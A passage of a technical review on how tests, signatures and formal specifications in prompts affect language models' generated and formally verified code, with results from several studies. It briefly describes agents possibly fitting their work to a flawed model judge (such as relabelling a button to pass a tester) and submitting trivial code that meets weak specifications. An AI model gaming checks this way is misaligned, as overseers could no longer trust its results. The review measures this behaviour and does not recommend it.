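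The evidence on efficiency is also mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which AGENTS.md files reduced the time and tokens Codex agents used. The cited study did not control for how the file's contents reached the agent.

### Definitions and functions from the surrounding code

To write a function's body, a model may need context showing which of the project's other functions and types it can use. Without that context, models tend to guess, as GPT-4o did when it imported nonexistent functions from a project's local packages.

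*Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* (2024) describes an early way to supply this context automatically. It uses a language server, a program that gives a code editor information about types and definitions. When the code has a gap, the server works out what type of value belongs there and looks up the definition of that type, then the definitions of any types it mentions. In one example, the missing body of a function called update has to return a Model and can use an Action. The server adds both definitions to the prompt, along with the headers of functions that might be useful. After the model fills the gap, the server can check the code without running it and report type errors as feedback for the model to correct.

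An agent can look up the same definitions with a few searches, but systems that can't search still depend on being given the right code. Nan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, *TICoder*, on functions from real projects. It is unrelated to the 2022 tool of the same name that asks users whether tests are correct. TICoder has a model plan the function in up to five steps, finds an existing function in the repository that could carry out each step, and adds examples of code that already calls those functions.

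With GPT-4o-mini, TICoder solved 31.0% of the 1,825 Python tasks in the DevEval benchmark. Removing the examples of calls lowered this to 30.0% and cut the average length by about half, from 2,824 tokens to 1,407. On the 230 Python tasks in CoderEval, the model solved 108 with one example per function, 114 with two and 104 with three, though differences this small could be due to chance.

When Nan and colleagues replaced the original description with the planned steps in the final prompt, the success rate on DevEval fell from 31.0% to 14.6%.

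### Showing tests without running them

TICoder also includes tests in two of its prompts, one for planning and one for writing the code. It never runs the tests before submitting the code, so removing them from the prompts shows what a model gains just from reading them.

Removing the tests from the planning prompt lowered the success rate from 31.0% to 30.5%, a loss of about nine tasks. Removing them from the final prompt instead lowered it to 27.8%, a loss of about 59. The tests in the final prompt raised the success rate three times as much as the examples of calls did, though they took up only about 30 tokens, a small fraction of the length of those examples.

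One task in the paper shows how tests can help with planning. The description calls for a function that loads a configuration file. The tests show that the file is in YAML, a common format for settings, so the plan can name the project's YAML loader and the search can find it. In most tasks, a model that misses such details while planning can presumably still pick them up from the final prompt.

The two results don't measure the total value of the tests, because Nan and colleagues always left them in one of the prompts. When the tests were only in the planning prompt, they could still affect the final code through the choice of functions. But the paper doesn't describe any separation between the tests in the prompt and those used to judge the code, so the measured gain may be too high for the same reason as in some of the function-level experiments.

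### From functions to classes

A class groups functions, called methods, that share data and often call one another. In *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a model first orders the methods of a class so that each one comes after those it calls. It then writes them one at a time from a prompt that includes the method's description and usually four visible tests. A program runs the tests, and the model gets up to three chances to repair a failing method.

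The researchers used separate hidden tests to judge 100 Python classes. For comparison, each model also wrote the classes without the visible tests in three ways: all at once, method by method, or each method independently. The table shows the best of these three results for five of the eight models.

| Model | Correct classes without tests | Correct classes with tests and repair | Classes that needed repair |
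|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 45 | 71 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47 | 68 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59 | 71 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 55 | 68 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 33 | 46 | 56 |

Every model that saw the tests also got the results of running them, but the repair counts partly separate the two effects for gpt-oss-120B. It got 26 more classes right, and only 12 classes needed any repair, so at least 14 of the 26 had another cause. Writing one method at a time probably wasn't that cause, because the model got only 29 classes right when it did that without tests. The better order may have helped a little, but reading the tests probably accounts for most of those 14.

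For the other models, the number of repaired classes is larger than the gain, so we can't tell from these counts whether the gain came from reading the tests or from running them. Liang, Ying and colleagues attribute many of the failures without tests to the lack of a feedback loop. That explanation understates the effect of having the tests in the prompt, at least for gpt-oss-120B.

Visible tests for single methods helped less with getting whole classes right. With tests and repair, gpt-oss-120B wrote about 91% of the methods correctly but only 71% of the classes, because one faulty method makes the whole class incorrect. It got 67% of the classes right when their methods depended on each other and 76% when they did not.

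Correcting the benchmark sometimes mattered as much as adding tests. The researchers repaired incomplete descriptions, signatures that did not match the intended code, and faulty judging tests. After these repairs, Gemini 3 Flash got 57 classes correct, up from 25, when it saw no tests and wrote each class in one go. The increase does not show how much the better descriptions helped, because the judging tests changed too.

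### Tests left over from earlier work

In an existing project, most of the tests an agent finds cover features that already work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured whether these tests help with the next feature. Its benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Language models wrote each request mainly from the tests that the developers had added at that point in the project's history. The benchmark hides those added tests from the agent and uses them to check its code.

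For this comparison, an agent received one new request in a repository where the code for all earlier requests had passed its tests. The agent had written that earlier code in one condition, and the project's developers had written it in the other. The agent made eight attempts from each starting point.

Cuadron and Gupta ran the experiment twice. In the first run, the grading process left the developers' tests for the earlier requests in the repository, where the agent could read and run them. In the second, grading used a separate copy, so the agent never saw those tests. The tests for the new request were hidden both times.

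The visible tests raised success on the new request by 4 to 5 percentage points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, whether the agent or the developers had written the earlier code. Both models succeeded 93% to 95% of the time with the tests hidden, so showing them eliminated more than half of the failures. The comparison covers 296 starting points in 121 repositories for Fable 5 and 280 in 120 repositories for GPT-5.6.

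Cuadron and Gupta give two explanations. The old tests protect against regressions (changes that break working code). They also reveal interface information, such as names, signatures and conventions, that the hidden tests for the new request depend on. For instance, if the existing tests always pass a file path as the first argument, a new function that follows this pattern is more likely to work with the new tests.

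The experiment can't show how much each explanation contributes. Regressions are clearly common, since breaking behavior unrelated to the request was the leading cause of failure for nine of the ten models when agents worked through whole chains without feedback. Letting one agent run the old tests without reading them would protect against regressions while leaking much less information. Giving another agent only the names and signatures from the tests would measure how much the leaked information helps.

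The size of the effect is also less certain than the sample suggests, because the two runs were separate and anything else that changed between them could have affected the results. Cuadron and Gupta discarded the comparison for two other models for this reason. GLM-5.2 appeared to do 4 to 5 points worse with visible tests, but a proxy server problem had disrupted its first run, and Kimi K3's first run used a different server set-up. GPT-6 Astra ran only with the tests hidden.

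### What running the tests adds

*From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of web applications, comes closest to isolating the effect of running tests. Every agent received the same tests, each listing a user's actions in the browser and the expected result. The baseline agent could read the tests but had no tools for running them in a browser and no repair loop. For the other agents, a second model ran the tests by clicking through the application and reported what had failed.

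The researchers compared three ways of using the results on 20 applications. An agent could build the whole application and then repair it, finish and test one feature at a time, or decide when to test. The table shows the average share of tests passed at the end, with a partial pass counting as half.

| Model writing the code | Model running the tests | Tests shown only | Whole application, then repair | One feature at a time | Agent decides |
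|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | 83.2% | 84.6% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax-M3 | 65.1% | 80.9% | 86.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | 70.6% | 79.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 81.8% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

Running the tests added 15 to 24 points for Sonnet and MiniMax, on top of any gain from reading the tests. It also used far more tokens. With Sonnet, repairing the whole application took 1.5 million extra tokens per application, and letting the agent decide took 4.0 million.

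Feedback helped only when it was accurate. As a tester, Qwen3.5 often failed to operate a button and then reported the button as broken. It marked 56% of its test runs as failures, compared with 21% when Sonnet tested the code that Qwen3.5 wrote. The false reports led to needless repairs. In the feature-by-feature version, the agent gave up on almost half the features, compared with 12% when Sonnet was the tester.

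Part of the gain may come from agents fitting their applications to the judge, since Sonnet also did the final scoring. In a check on small programs, the testing method gave the right verdict in all 20 tests of broken programs but in only 15 of 20 tests of working ones. In one case, the tester looked for a button labeled "Add" when the label was "+". An agent that gets this report can change the label, but the baseline agent gets no such report. Fitting to the judge is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because MiniMax gained about as much as Sonnet even though it ran its own tests during development.

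Feedback can help even when it gives no details. In another experiment with the 20-request chains, Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, without naming or showing a test, and allowed one repair after each failed request. The share of chains whose final code passed every test rose from 51% to 59% on average, and individual models gained 1 to 22 points. The repairs took 47 to 294 extra model calls per chain. Working without details also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke a passing test by 3 to 9 points.

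GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 fixed about as many mistakes after one message that named the failing tests as after three rounds of being told only that something was wrong. So running a test helps an agent both by showing whether its code passes and by showing which requirement it missed.

### Who writes the tests

The tests an agent received made more difference in *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) than in any experiment above. TDFlow divides the repair of a software issue among several agents. One reads the failing tests and their error messages, explores the repository and proposes a change. If any tests still fail, a separate agent examines each failure with a debugger and writes a report. The first agent uses these reports in its next attempt.

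Han and colleagues ran TDFlow on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5. In one version, it received the human-written tests that the benchmark normally hides. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests from the issue description.

| Tests | Issues resolved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 94.3% | $1.01 |
| Human-written, no debugging agents | 87.2% | $0.73 |
| Model-written | 68.0% | $4.12 |

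Writing the tests accounted for only $1.29 of the $4.12. Most of the rest was spent trying to pass them, probably because many were wrong, so no correct change could pass them.

The 26-point gap overstates the advantage of human tests. TDFlow received the same tests that were used to grade its code, so 94.3% is the rate at which it passed tests it could see and run. Those tests also contain interface details that some SWE-bench descriptions omit, as in the pylint case. Han and colleagues could not run 45 of the 500 issues. The 94.3% corresponds to 429 of the other 455, and counting the 45 as failures would lower it to 85.8%. The 68.0% is consistent with 340 of 500, but no whole number of issues out of 455 rounds to it, so the two rates may not cover the same issues.

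Systems that have access to the tests still differ widely in how many issues they resolve. On SWE-bench Lite, Han and colleagues gave the human-written tests to four other systems, all using GPT-4.1. Three resolved 48% to 49% of the issues. The fourth, Agentless, which generates up to 40 changes and uses the tests to choose one, resolved 61.0%. TDFlow resolved 88.8%, or about 82% if the 22 issues it could not run count as failures. All five systems could run the tests, so much of the difference must come from how they used the results.

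Model-written tests worked nearly as well when they were valid, meaning that they failed on the original code and passed after the developers' fix. TDFlow resolved 93.3% of the issues for which all the model's tests were valid. Han and colleagues conclude that it does not matter who writes a test as long as it captures the problem. They may be right, but issues for which a model can write valid tests are probably also easier to fix, which would raise the success rate regardless of how much the tests helped.

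Writing valid tests was still difficult for some of the models in the 2026 experiments. Cuadron and Gupta asked four of them to write tests from a request alone, then ran the tests on the developers' correct code. That code passed all of a model's tests only 30% to 56% of the time. An agent that trusted such tests would often have to change correct code to pass them.

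## Why did a signature and tests worsen GPT-4's verified code in Dafny?

GPT-4 wrote a postcondition about half as often when given a signature and three tests as when given the description alone. A postcondition states what the code must achieve, and without one Dafny has very little to prove. Misu and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if GPT-4's code passed Dafny's check and had a postcondition that specified the correct result. Adding the signature and tests lowered the share of problems GPT-4 solved from 19% to 10%.

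### How Dafny checks a program

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes a method, which is much like a Python function, together with a formal specification. The verifier then tries to prove that the method meets the specification for every allowed input, not just a few test cases. Misu and colleagues illustrate this with FindSmallest, a method that takes an array of numbers, `s`, and returns its smallest element, `min`. The table shows the method's main annotations.

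| Annotation | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | `requires s.Length > 0` | The array is not empty. |
| First postcondition | `ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < s.Length ==> min <= s[i]` | No element is smaller than the result. |
| Second postcondition | `ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < s.Length && min == s[i]` | The result is one of the elements. |
| Loop invariant | `invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> min <= s[k]` | No element checked so far is smaller than the current result. |

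The code that calls the method must meet the precondition, and the method must then meet the postconditions. For the array [1, 2, 3], the first postcondition alone would allow the result −100 and the second alone would allow 3, but together they allow only 1. A strong postcondition (or set of postconditions) allows only the intended result, while a weak one also allows wrong results.

The method starts with the first element as its result. It then loops through the rest of the array and replaces the result whenever it finds a smaller number. The array can have any length, so the verifier can't follow the loop step by step to its end. Instead, the verifier needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass.

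The proof works by induction. Before the first pass, the method has checked only the first element, which is also the current result, so the invariant holds. If it holds before a pass, comparing the result with the next element extends it to that element. When the loop ends, the method has checked every element, so the invariant means the same as the first postcondition. Another invariant, that the current result is one of the elements checked so far, leads to the second postcondition in the same way.

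Dafny turns these steps into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automated solver. Z3 sometimes fails to prove a true formula, so a correct method can fail verification. The programmer then has to add hints, such as a more precise invariant. Even this simple method has six lines of annotations for five lines of code.

### Why a method with no postcondition passes

According to Dafny's *Quick Reference*, an omitted postcondition defaults to "true", which every result satisfies. Suppose a programmer deletes both postconditions from FindSmallest and replaces the loop with `min := s[0]`. Dafny accepts the method even though it now returns 3 for the array [3, 1, 2]. Dafny still proves that the method finishes and never reads outside the array, but it no longer checks that the result is the smallest element.

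A test can expose the missing postcondition. The FindSmallest example includes a short main program that calls the method on [1, 2, 3] and asserts that the result is 1. Dafny tries to prove this assertion before the program runs, whereas Python would run the function and check its output. According to *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Dafny's proof uses only the method's preconditions and postconditions, not the code inside. The assertion holds with both postconditions because they leave 1 as the only possible result. If they are missing, nothing specifies the result, so Dafny rejects the assertion even if the code is correct.

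Misu and colleagues put tests like this in one of their prompts, but when verifying GPT-4's methods, they did not add calls to them. Dafny therefore never checked whether a method satisfied the tests, and a method could pass without a postcondition.

### Three prompts for 178 problems

Misu and colleagues took their problems from the hand-checked part of MBPP. They removed tasks that depend on Python's own data types or libraries, drew a random sample of 228 and set 50 aside as examples. They translated the descriptions, signatures and tests of the other 178 into Dafny and gave each problem to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 with three different prompts.

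The Contextless prompt contained only the description and a request for a Dafny method. The Signature prompt added the signature and three tests that the code should satisfy. Neither prompt mentioned postconditions or asked for code that Dafny could verify.

The third prompt included five worked examples. To choose them, the researchers first had the model draft a signature and postconditions for the new problem. A search program then used this draft to find the most similar methods among the 50 set aside. Each example gave the signature, the preconditions, the postconditions in plain English, and then the code with its formal annotations. The instructions also described the model as good at writing code that Dafny can verify. In the printed version of this prompt, the new problem has only a description, without a signature or tests. Preparing the 50 examples took two of the researchers about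 220 hours.

The study measures verification with verify@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes Dafny's check. Two of the researchers also read every verified method and labeled its postconditions strong, weak or wrong. One weak postcondition, for a method that interleaves three sequences, specified only the length of the result, so any sequence of that length would satisfy it. A wrong postcondition describes a different task. One problem was to remove from a list every number that occurs more than once, but GPT-4 specified and wrote a method that keeps one copy of each.

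| GPT-4's results on 178 problems | Description only | Signature and tests | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, one attempt | 58 | 59 | 86 |
| Verified, five attempts | 104 | 95 | 114 |
| Of these, with a postcondition | 56 | 30 | 114 |
| Of these, with a strong postcondition | 34 | 18 | 103 |

The success rates in the last row are 19%, 10% and 58%. Misu and colleagues called the result for the signature and tests surprising because they had expected this prompt to help, as similar prompts do in other languages. Tests did help GPT-4 on MBPP problems in Python.

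### Where the loss comes from

With one attempt per problem, GPT-4's methods passed verification about equally often with the first two prompts. With five attempts, they passed on nine fewer problems when the prompt included the signature and tests. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one in three experiments. This estimate treats the two sets of results as independent because the published totals do not show which problems GPT-4 solved with each prompt.

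The fall from 34 to 18 problems with strong postconditions is harder to explain by chance, as the same calculation gives about one in 60. McNemar's test would be more suitable because both prompts used the same problems, and the totals are enough to put a limit on its result. The evidence is weakest if no problem had a strong postcondition with both prompts, in which case there would be 34 losses and 18 gains. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven in about one experiment in 27. Each problem that succeeded with both prompts reduces the losses and the gains by one, which makes the split more uneven and less likely to arise by chance.

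The counts for unverified methods help show where the loss occurred. The table adds them to the verified methods to give the number of problems for which GPT-4 returned code, which was 177 with the description alone and 175 with the signature and tests.

| GPT-4's methods | Description only | Signature and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Methods with a postcondition | 104 of 177 (59%) | 52 of 175 (30%) |
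| Share of these that passed verification | 56 of 104 (54%) | 30 of 52 (58%) |
| Share of those that had a strong postcondition | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Methods without a postcondition | 73 of 177 (41%) | 123 of 175 (70%) |
| Share of these that passed verification | 48 of 73 (66%) | 65 of 123 (53%) |

When GPT-4 wrote a postcondition, its method was about as likely to pass with either prompt, and the postcondition was about as likely to be strong. If GPT-4 had written postconditions for 59% of its methods instead of 30% when given the signature and tests, and the other two rates had stayed the same, it would have produced about 36 verified methods with strong postconditions, slightly more than with the description alone. This estimate is rough, because the problems for which GPT-4 left out a postcondition may have been harder to specify, but it suggests that the missing postconditions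 can account for the whole loss.

The researchers report one method per problem but do not say how they chose it when several of the five attempts passed. They may sometimes have chosen a method without a postcondition when another attempt had a strong one. This could have affected the results for both prompts.

More type and name errors may have kept the signature and tests from raising the number of verified methods, even though methods without a postcondition are easier to verify. Dafny reports these errors when code uses a value of the wrong type or a name that Dafny can't find. The number of unverified methods with these errors rose from 14 with the description alone to 30 with the signature and tests, a difference that chance would produce in only about one experiment in a hundred. Syntax errors fell slightly, from 51 to 44.

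Misu and colleagues do not explain the rise in type errors. One possible cause is that the signature forced GPT-4 to use a less convenient type for some tasks, although the study did not test this. For example, in a task to find the elements that two arrays share, the dataset's signature specifies an array as the return type, but GPT-4's published solution returns a sequence. A Dafny program can extend a sequence one element at a time, but it must fix an array's length when it creates the array.

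### How accurate the labels are

The two researchers labeled the postconditions independently and agreed closely, but later checks found that they had labeled some weak postconditions as strong. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, replaced the code in a method with a fixed result and checked whether Dafny still accepted it. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the shared elements are 4 and 5, but Dafny also accepted a result containing only 4. The postcondition required every returned number to be in both arrays but did not require the method to return every shared number. Lahiri found at least three such cases among the 64 specifications that the tool could check.

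In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) checked 218 of the study's methods, which came from both models and several prompts. To show that a specification was strong, they called the method twice with the same input and asked Dafny to prove that the two results were equal. The proof can use only the method's specification, so it succeeds only if the specification allows a single result. To show that a specification was weak, they looked for a different version of the code that also passed verification but returned another result for the same input.

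They changed 19 labels from strong to weak, about a tenth of the methods originally labeled strong, and one from weak to strong. In that last case, the specification allowed only one result, but that result was wrong for the task, so the original label was still reasonable.

Silva and colleagues do not report how many of the 19 mislabeled methods came from each prompt. If the errors were spread evenly, the 34 problems solved with the description alone would fall to about 31, and the 18 solved with the signature and tests to about 16. The two prompts would solve the same number of problems only if at least 16 of the 19 mislabeled methods came from the description-only prompt, which is unlikely because that prompt produced fewer than a fifth of the methods labeled strong.

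### PaLM-2 did not clearly get worse

Misu and colleagues conclude that the signature and tests reduced the performance of both models, but their figures do not support this for PaLM-2. None of its methods passed verification with the description alone, while 12 passed with the signature and tests. Only one of the 12 had a postcondition, and it was strong, so the number of fully successful methods rose from zero to one. That change is too small to show an effect on correct verified code.

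The comparison for PaLM-2 is also less fair than the one for GPT-4. The researchers chose the temperature separately for each model and prompt, based on how often methods passed verification on a sample of 50 problems. GPT-4 ran at 0.75 with both prompts, but PaLM-2 ran at 0 with the description alone and at 0.5 with the signature and tests, so the temperature could explain part of its improvement.

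PaLM-2 got worse in one respect: it wrote postconditions for 59% of its methods when given only the description, but for 36% when also given the signature and tests. GPT-4's share fell similarly, from 59% to 30%. But all 176 methods that PaLM-2 wrote from the description alone had syntax errors, so Dafny couldn't check any of their postconditions. For a model that could barely write valid Dafny code, a correct signature may have been more useful than an extra postcondition.

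PaLM-2's counts also varied. Given the signature and tests, it solved 12 problems with one attempt, 9 with three and 12 with five. The total could not have fallen if the three attempts had included the first one, so the researchers must have run the settings separately. This variation is another reason not to conclude much from GPT-4's difference between 104 and 95 verified methods.

### Why GPT-4 may have left out postconditions

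The tests may have made the task look like ordinary programming. In most languages, programmers describe a function's behavior with tests rather than formal postconditions. GPT-4's training data probably contained far more of this code than Dafny code, and the prompt included no warning that the tests were not enough. GPT-4 may have treated the three tests as the specification and focused on passing them. No one has tested this hypothesis.

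The loop invariant counts do not fit this explanation especially well. Ordinary code has no formal loop invariants either, so they should also have become much rarer, but GPT-4 wrote them in 38% of its methods with the description alone and in 33% with the signature and tests. Among verified methods without a postcondition, the number with loop invariants rose from 13 to 22. GPT-4 was still writing annotations to help with a proof, even when it had not stated the main thing to prove. Some of these invariants may have served only to show that the code stays within array bounds.

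GPT-4 may instead have copied the signature unchanged. In Dafny, preconditions and postconditions go between a method's signature and its body. The prompt gave a signature with neither, so GPT-4 may have treated it as the complete heading and gone straight to the body. The share of its methods with preconditions also fell, from 63% to 44%, while the share with loop invariants, which go in the body, changed much less.

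PaLM-2's results fit this explanation only in part. It wrote postconditions less often, but the share of its methods with preconditions rose from 2 of 176 to 62 of 174. Both explanations could be right, since the tests might have made a bare signature look sufficient. Misu and colleagues always added the signature and tests together, so their results can't show which one caused the change.

GPT-4 probably did not copy the tests into its answers. A copied test would have caused a verification error in any method without a postcondition, as in the FindSmallest example, but the researchers' list of errors includes no failed assertions.

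Mistakes in the tests may have done some harm. Lahiri found several tests in the published dataset that the researchers had copied incorrectly from Python. One gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. A model given such a test cannot satisfy both the description and the test. The researchers would have noticed these mistakes if they had used Dafny to prove the tests for a method with a strong postcondition. But Lahiri mentions only a few such tests, too few to explain why postconditions disappeared from so many methods.

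GPT-4 could write postconditions much more reliably when its prompt included worked examples. It included a postcondition in all 175 methods it returned, and PaLM-2 did so in all of its methods too. Every example contained a postcondition and explained how to arrive at it, so the models had a clear pattern to follow. Dafny verified 52 of PaLM-2's methods, 35 of them with strong postconditions.

The kinds of errors also changed, and more of GPT-4's failures came from the proof itself when it was given the worked examples. With the description alone, 65 of its 73 unverified methods had errors in syntax, types or names, so Dafny never tried to prove them. With the worked examples, only 31 of 61 did. Faulty loop invariants rose from 4 to 23, and postconditions that Dafny could not prove rose from 3 to 13.

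This prompt explicitly asked for verifiable code, showed correct Dafny syntax and broke the task into steps. The study did not test these changes separately, so a one-line request for postconditions might have reversed much of the decline in verified code that GPT-4 showed with the signature and tests.

### Evidence from newer models

There appears to be no full replication with newer models. Misu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that had been available for only 14 days, and they expected later models to give different and probably better results.

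For the closest comparison, *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 11 problems from a programming contest site, with and without a signature. The models had up to five attempts at each problem, at five temperatures. The table shows the best result for three models.

| Model | Verified without a signature | Verified with a signature |
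|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 6 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

The result at the best temperature could have been luck, especially with so few problems. But GPT-OSS-120B verified no problems at any temperature without a signature and at least six at every temperature with one, so its improvement is probably real. Without a signature, most of its attempts had syntax errors. Gemma, which already wrote valid Dafny fairly often, gained little. GPT-4 and PaLM-2 showed a similar pattern. A signature seems to help most when a model has trouble writing valid Dafny.

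These results do not contradict the loss that Misu and colleagues found, because Erfan and colleagues report how many methods passed verification, not how many had postconditions. On that measure, GPT-4's results had hardly changed either. Erfan and colleagues also ran the generated code on a large set of tests to catch methods that passed verification only because their specifications were too weak. These tests can reveal wrong code, but correct code with no postcondition would pass both the tests and the verifier. The researchers say they also checked the specifications by hand, but do not report how many were strong.

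It is also unclear whether their prompt included tests. Their research question mentions tests alongside the signature, but the printed prompt has a slot only for the signature. Some published figures also conflict. For Qwen 3.6-35B without a signature, one table shows at most 2 of 11 problems verified at any temperature, while another lists 438 successes in 470 runs.

Other studies have used Dafny versions of MBPP problems for different purposes. In *ATLAS*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) used Misu and colleagues' benchmark to measure how training on verified programs affects a model. In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 a finished program and its specification, and asked only for the annotations needed to complete the proof. Because the models did not have to write postconditions, the results do not show whether newer models would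 still omit them when given a signature and tests.

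## Which added context helps a model write verified code?

A formal specification is the most useful addition to a prompt when a model has to write verified code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced verified Dafny programs for 86% of one set of tasks when given the specification, but for only 29% when given a description and a signature. Once a model has the specification, adding a description makes little difference. Tests can help by revealing mistakes in the specification.

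### Six levels of information

Shefer, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, measured both rates on problems from HumanEval. Besides Dafny, they used Nagini, which verifies a restricted form of Python, and Verus, which does the same for Rust. Claude could repair each program up to five times using the verifier's error messages. They ran the experiment five times and counted a problem as solved if any run succeeded.

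| Claude received | Claude had to write | Dafny (132 problems) | Nagini (106) | Verus (55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and code | Proof | 86% | 66% | 45% |
| Code and helper functions | Specification and proof | 79% | 54% | 31% |
| Specification | Code and proof | 86% | 63% | 36% |
| Specification and description | Code and proof | 82% | 63% | 40% |
| Description, signature and helper functions | Specification, code and proof | 61% | 42% | 24% |
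| Description and signature | Specification, code and proof | 29% | 15% | 15% |

"Proof" here means the loop invariants and other annotations that the verifier needs. The helper functions define terms that the specification uses. For example, one task is to return the sum and product of a list of numbers, and its specification requires the second result to equal `prod(nums)`. The helper function `prod` gives 1 for an empty list, and otherwise the first number times the product of the rest. The code itself may not call `prod`.

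Adding a description to the specification lowered the number of solved problems from 114 to 108 in Dafny, left it at 67 in Nagini and raised it from 20 to 22 in Verus. Adding working code to the specification also made little difference in Dafny, where Claude solved 113 problems with the code and 114 without it. A model that writes its own code has more to do, but it can choose a version that is easy to prove correct.

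The fall from 82% to 29% in Dafny reflects a harder task as well as missing information. In the last two rows, Claude also had to write the specification, and the researchers accepted it only if it was at least as strong as their own. To check this, they wrote a second method that had the reference specification and only called Claude's method. A verifier checks a call using the called method's specification, so the second method passed only if Claude's specification implied the reference.

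This check sometimes rejects good answers. Without `prod`, Claude has to define the product itself, and the verifier then has to prove that the two definitions always agree. If Claude's definition starts from the end of the list instead of the beginning, that takes a proof by induction, which the verifier may not find. Shefer and colleagues report that verifiers sometimes failed even when the two definitions were indistinguishable, and they attribute the low scores in the last row to this check. Claude solved 42 more problems in Dafny with the helper functions, but for some of those, its specification without them may have been right and the verifier could not confirm it.

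When Claude had to write the specification itself, it solved 79% of the Dafny problems if given working code and helper functions, compared with 61% if given the description, signature and helper functions. With working code, the model doesn't have to write its own, and the code settles edge cases that a description may leave open.

### Adding a description to a specification

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a description on nine models' "vericoding", their word for writing verified code from a formal specification. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean, where the author usually has to spell out more of the proof. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These figures exclude tasks that failed quality checks and a large group of Lean tasks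 with weaker specifications.

Those rates count a task as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it. The best single-model scores were 67.5% in Dafny (Claude Opus 4.1), 30.9% in Verus (GPT-5) and 17.9% in Lean (GPT-5). Each model usually had five attempts and saw the error messages from earlier ones. The researchers withheld tests from the models, so the benchmark can't show whether tests in the prompt help.

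Bursuc and colleagues measured the effect of a description only on tasks from another benchmark, Verina, in their Dafny and Verus versions. Each model attempted these tasks once from the specification alone and once with the description added. The table shows four of the nine models.

| Model | Dafny, specification only | Dafny, description added | Verus, specification only | Verus, description added |
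|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.4% | 68.8% | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 73.2% | 66.9% | 26.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.8% | 68.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.9% | 49.0% | 12.8% | 18.5% |
| Average of all nine | 63.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Solved by at least one | 87.3% | 86.6% | 46.8% | 37.8% |

The researchers found no statistically significant improvement and did not run the test on the rest of the benchmark, so the result covers about 157 short tasks. It agrees with the results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The likely reason is that a complete specification already contains the behavioural information in the description.

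A description may still help in ways that these scores don't measure. The benchmark accepts any code that meets the specification, even when the specification is too weak. A model given only a weak specification can submit a trivial solution, while a model also given the description may attempt the intended task, which is harder to prove. The second model would be more helpful to a programmer but could score lower. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from another language.

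Specifications also tend to leave out speed. According to *P³* (2026), a study of how agents plan verified programs, agents can satisfy some Verina specifications with exponential-time algorithms, which become impractically slow as the input grows. A description could include a speed requirement.

### When the model has to write the specification

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks that scores code, specifications and proofs separately. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, produced correct code 72.6% of the time, correct specifications 52.3% and successful proofs only 4.9%.

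Adding the reference specification to the prompt consistently improved the models' code, as judged by tests. Adding the reference code did not consistently improve the specifications they wrote. The share of correct specifications went from 51.0% to 50.6% for o4-mini, from 42.6% to 43.9% for GPT-4.1 and from 45.0% to 43.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ye and colleagues suggest that code contains details that distract a model from stating what the result should be.

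They credit the improvement in code to the models' understanding of the specifications, which they had written so that a model could not simply copy them as code. But a specification is also a sample of valid Lean that deals with the same data, so it may have helped the models more with the language than with the task. The errors are consistent with this explanation. In the benchmark's main results, 25.8% of o3's programs did not compile, while only 1.6% compiled and failed a test. For GPT-4o-mini, the shares were 70.1% and 1.4%. Comparing the compilation errors with and without the specification would show how much of the gain came from help with the language.

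*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a stricter test, with 161 Lean problems based on HumanEval. A model must first write a specification from the description, then prove it equivalent to a reference specification that it did not see while writing. Separately, it is given the reference specification and must write code and prove that the code meets it. The best systems in 2025 completed the specification task for only 3 problems, the coding task for 14, and both for one.

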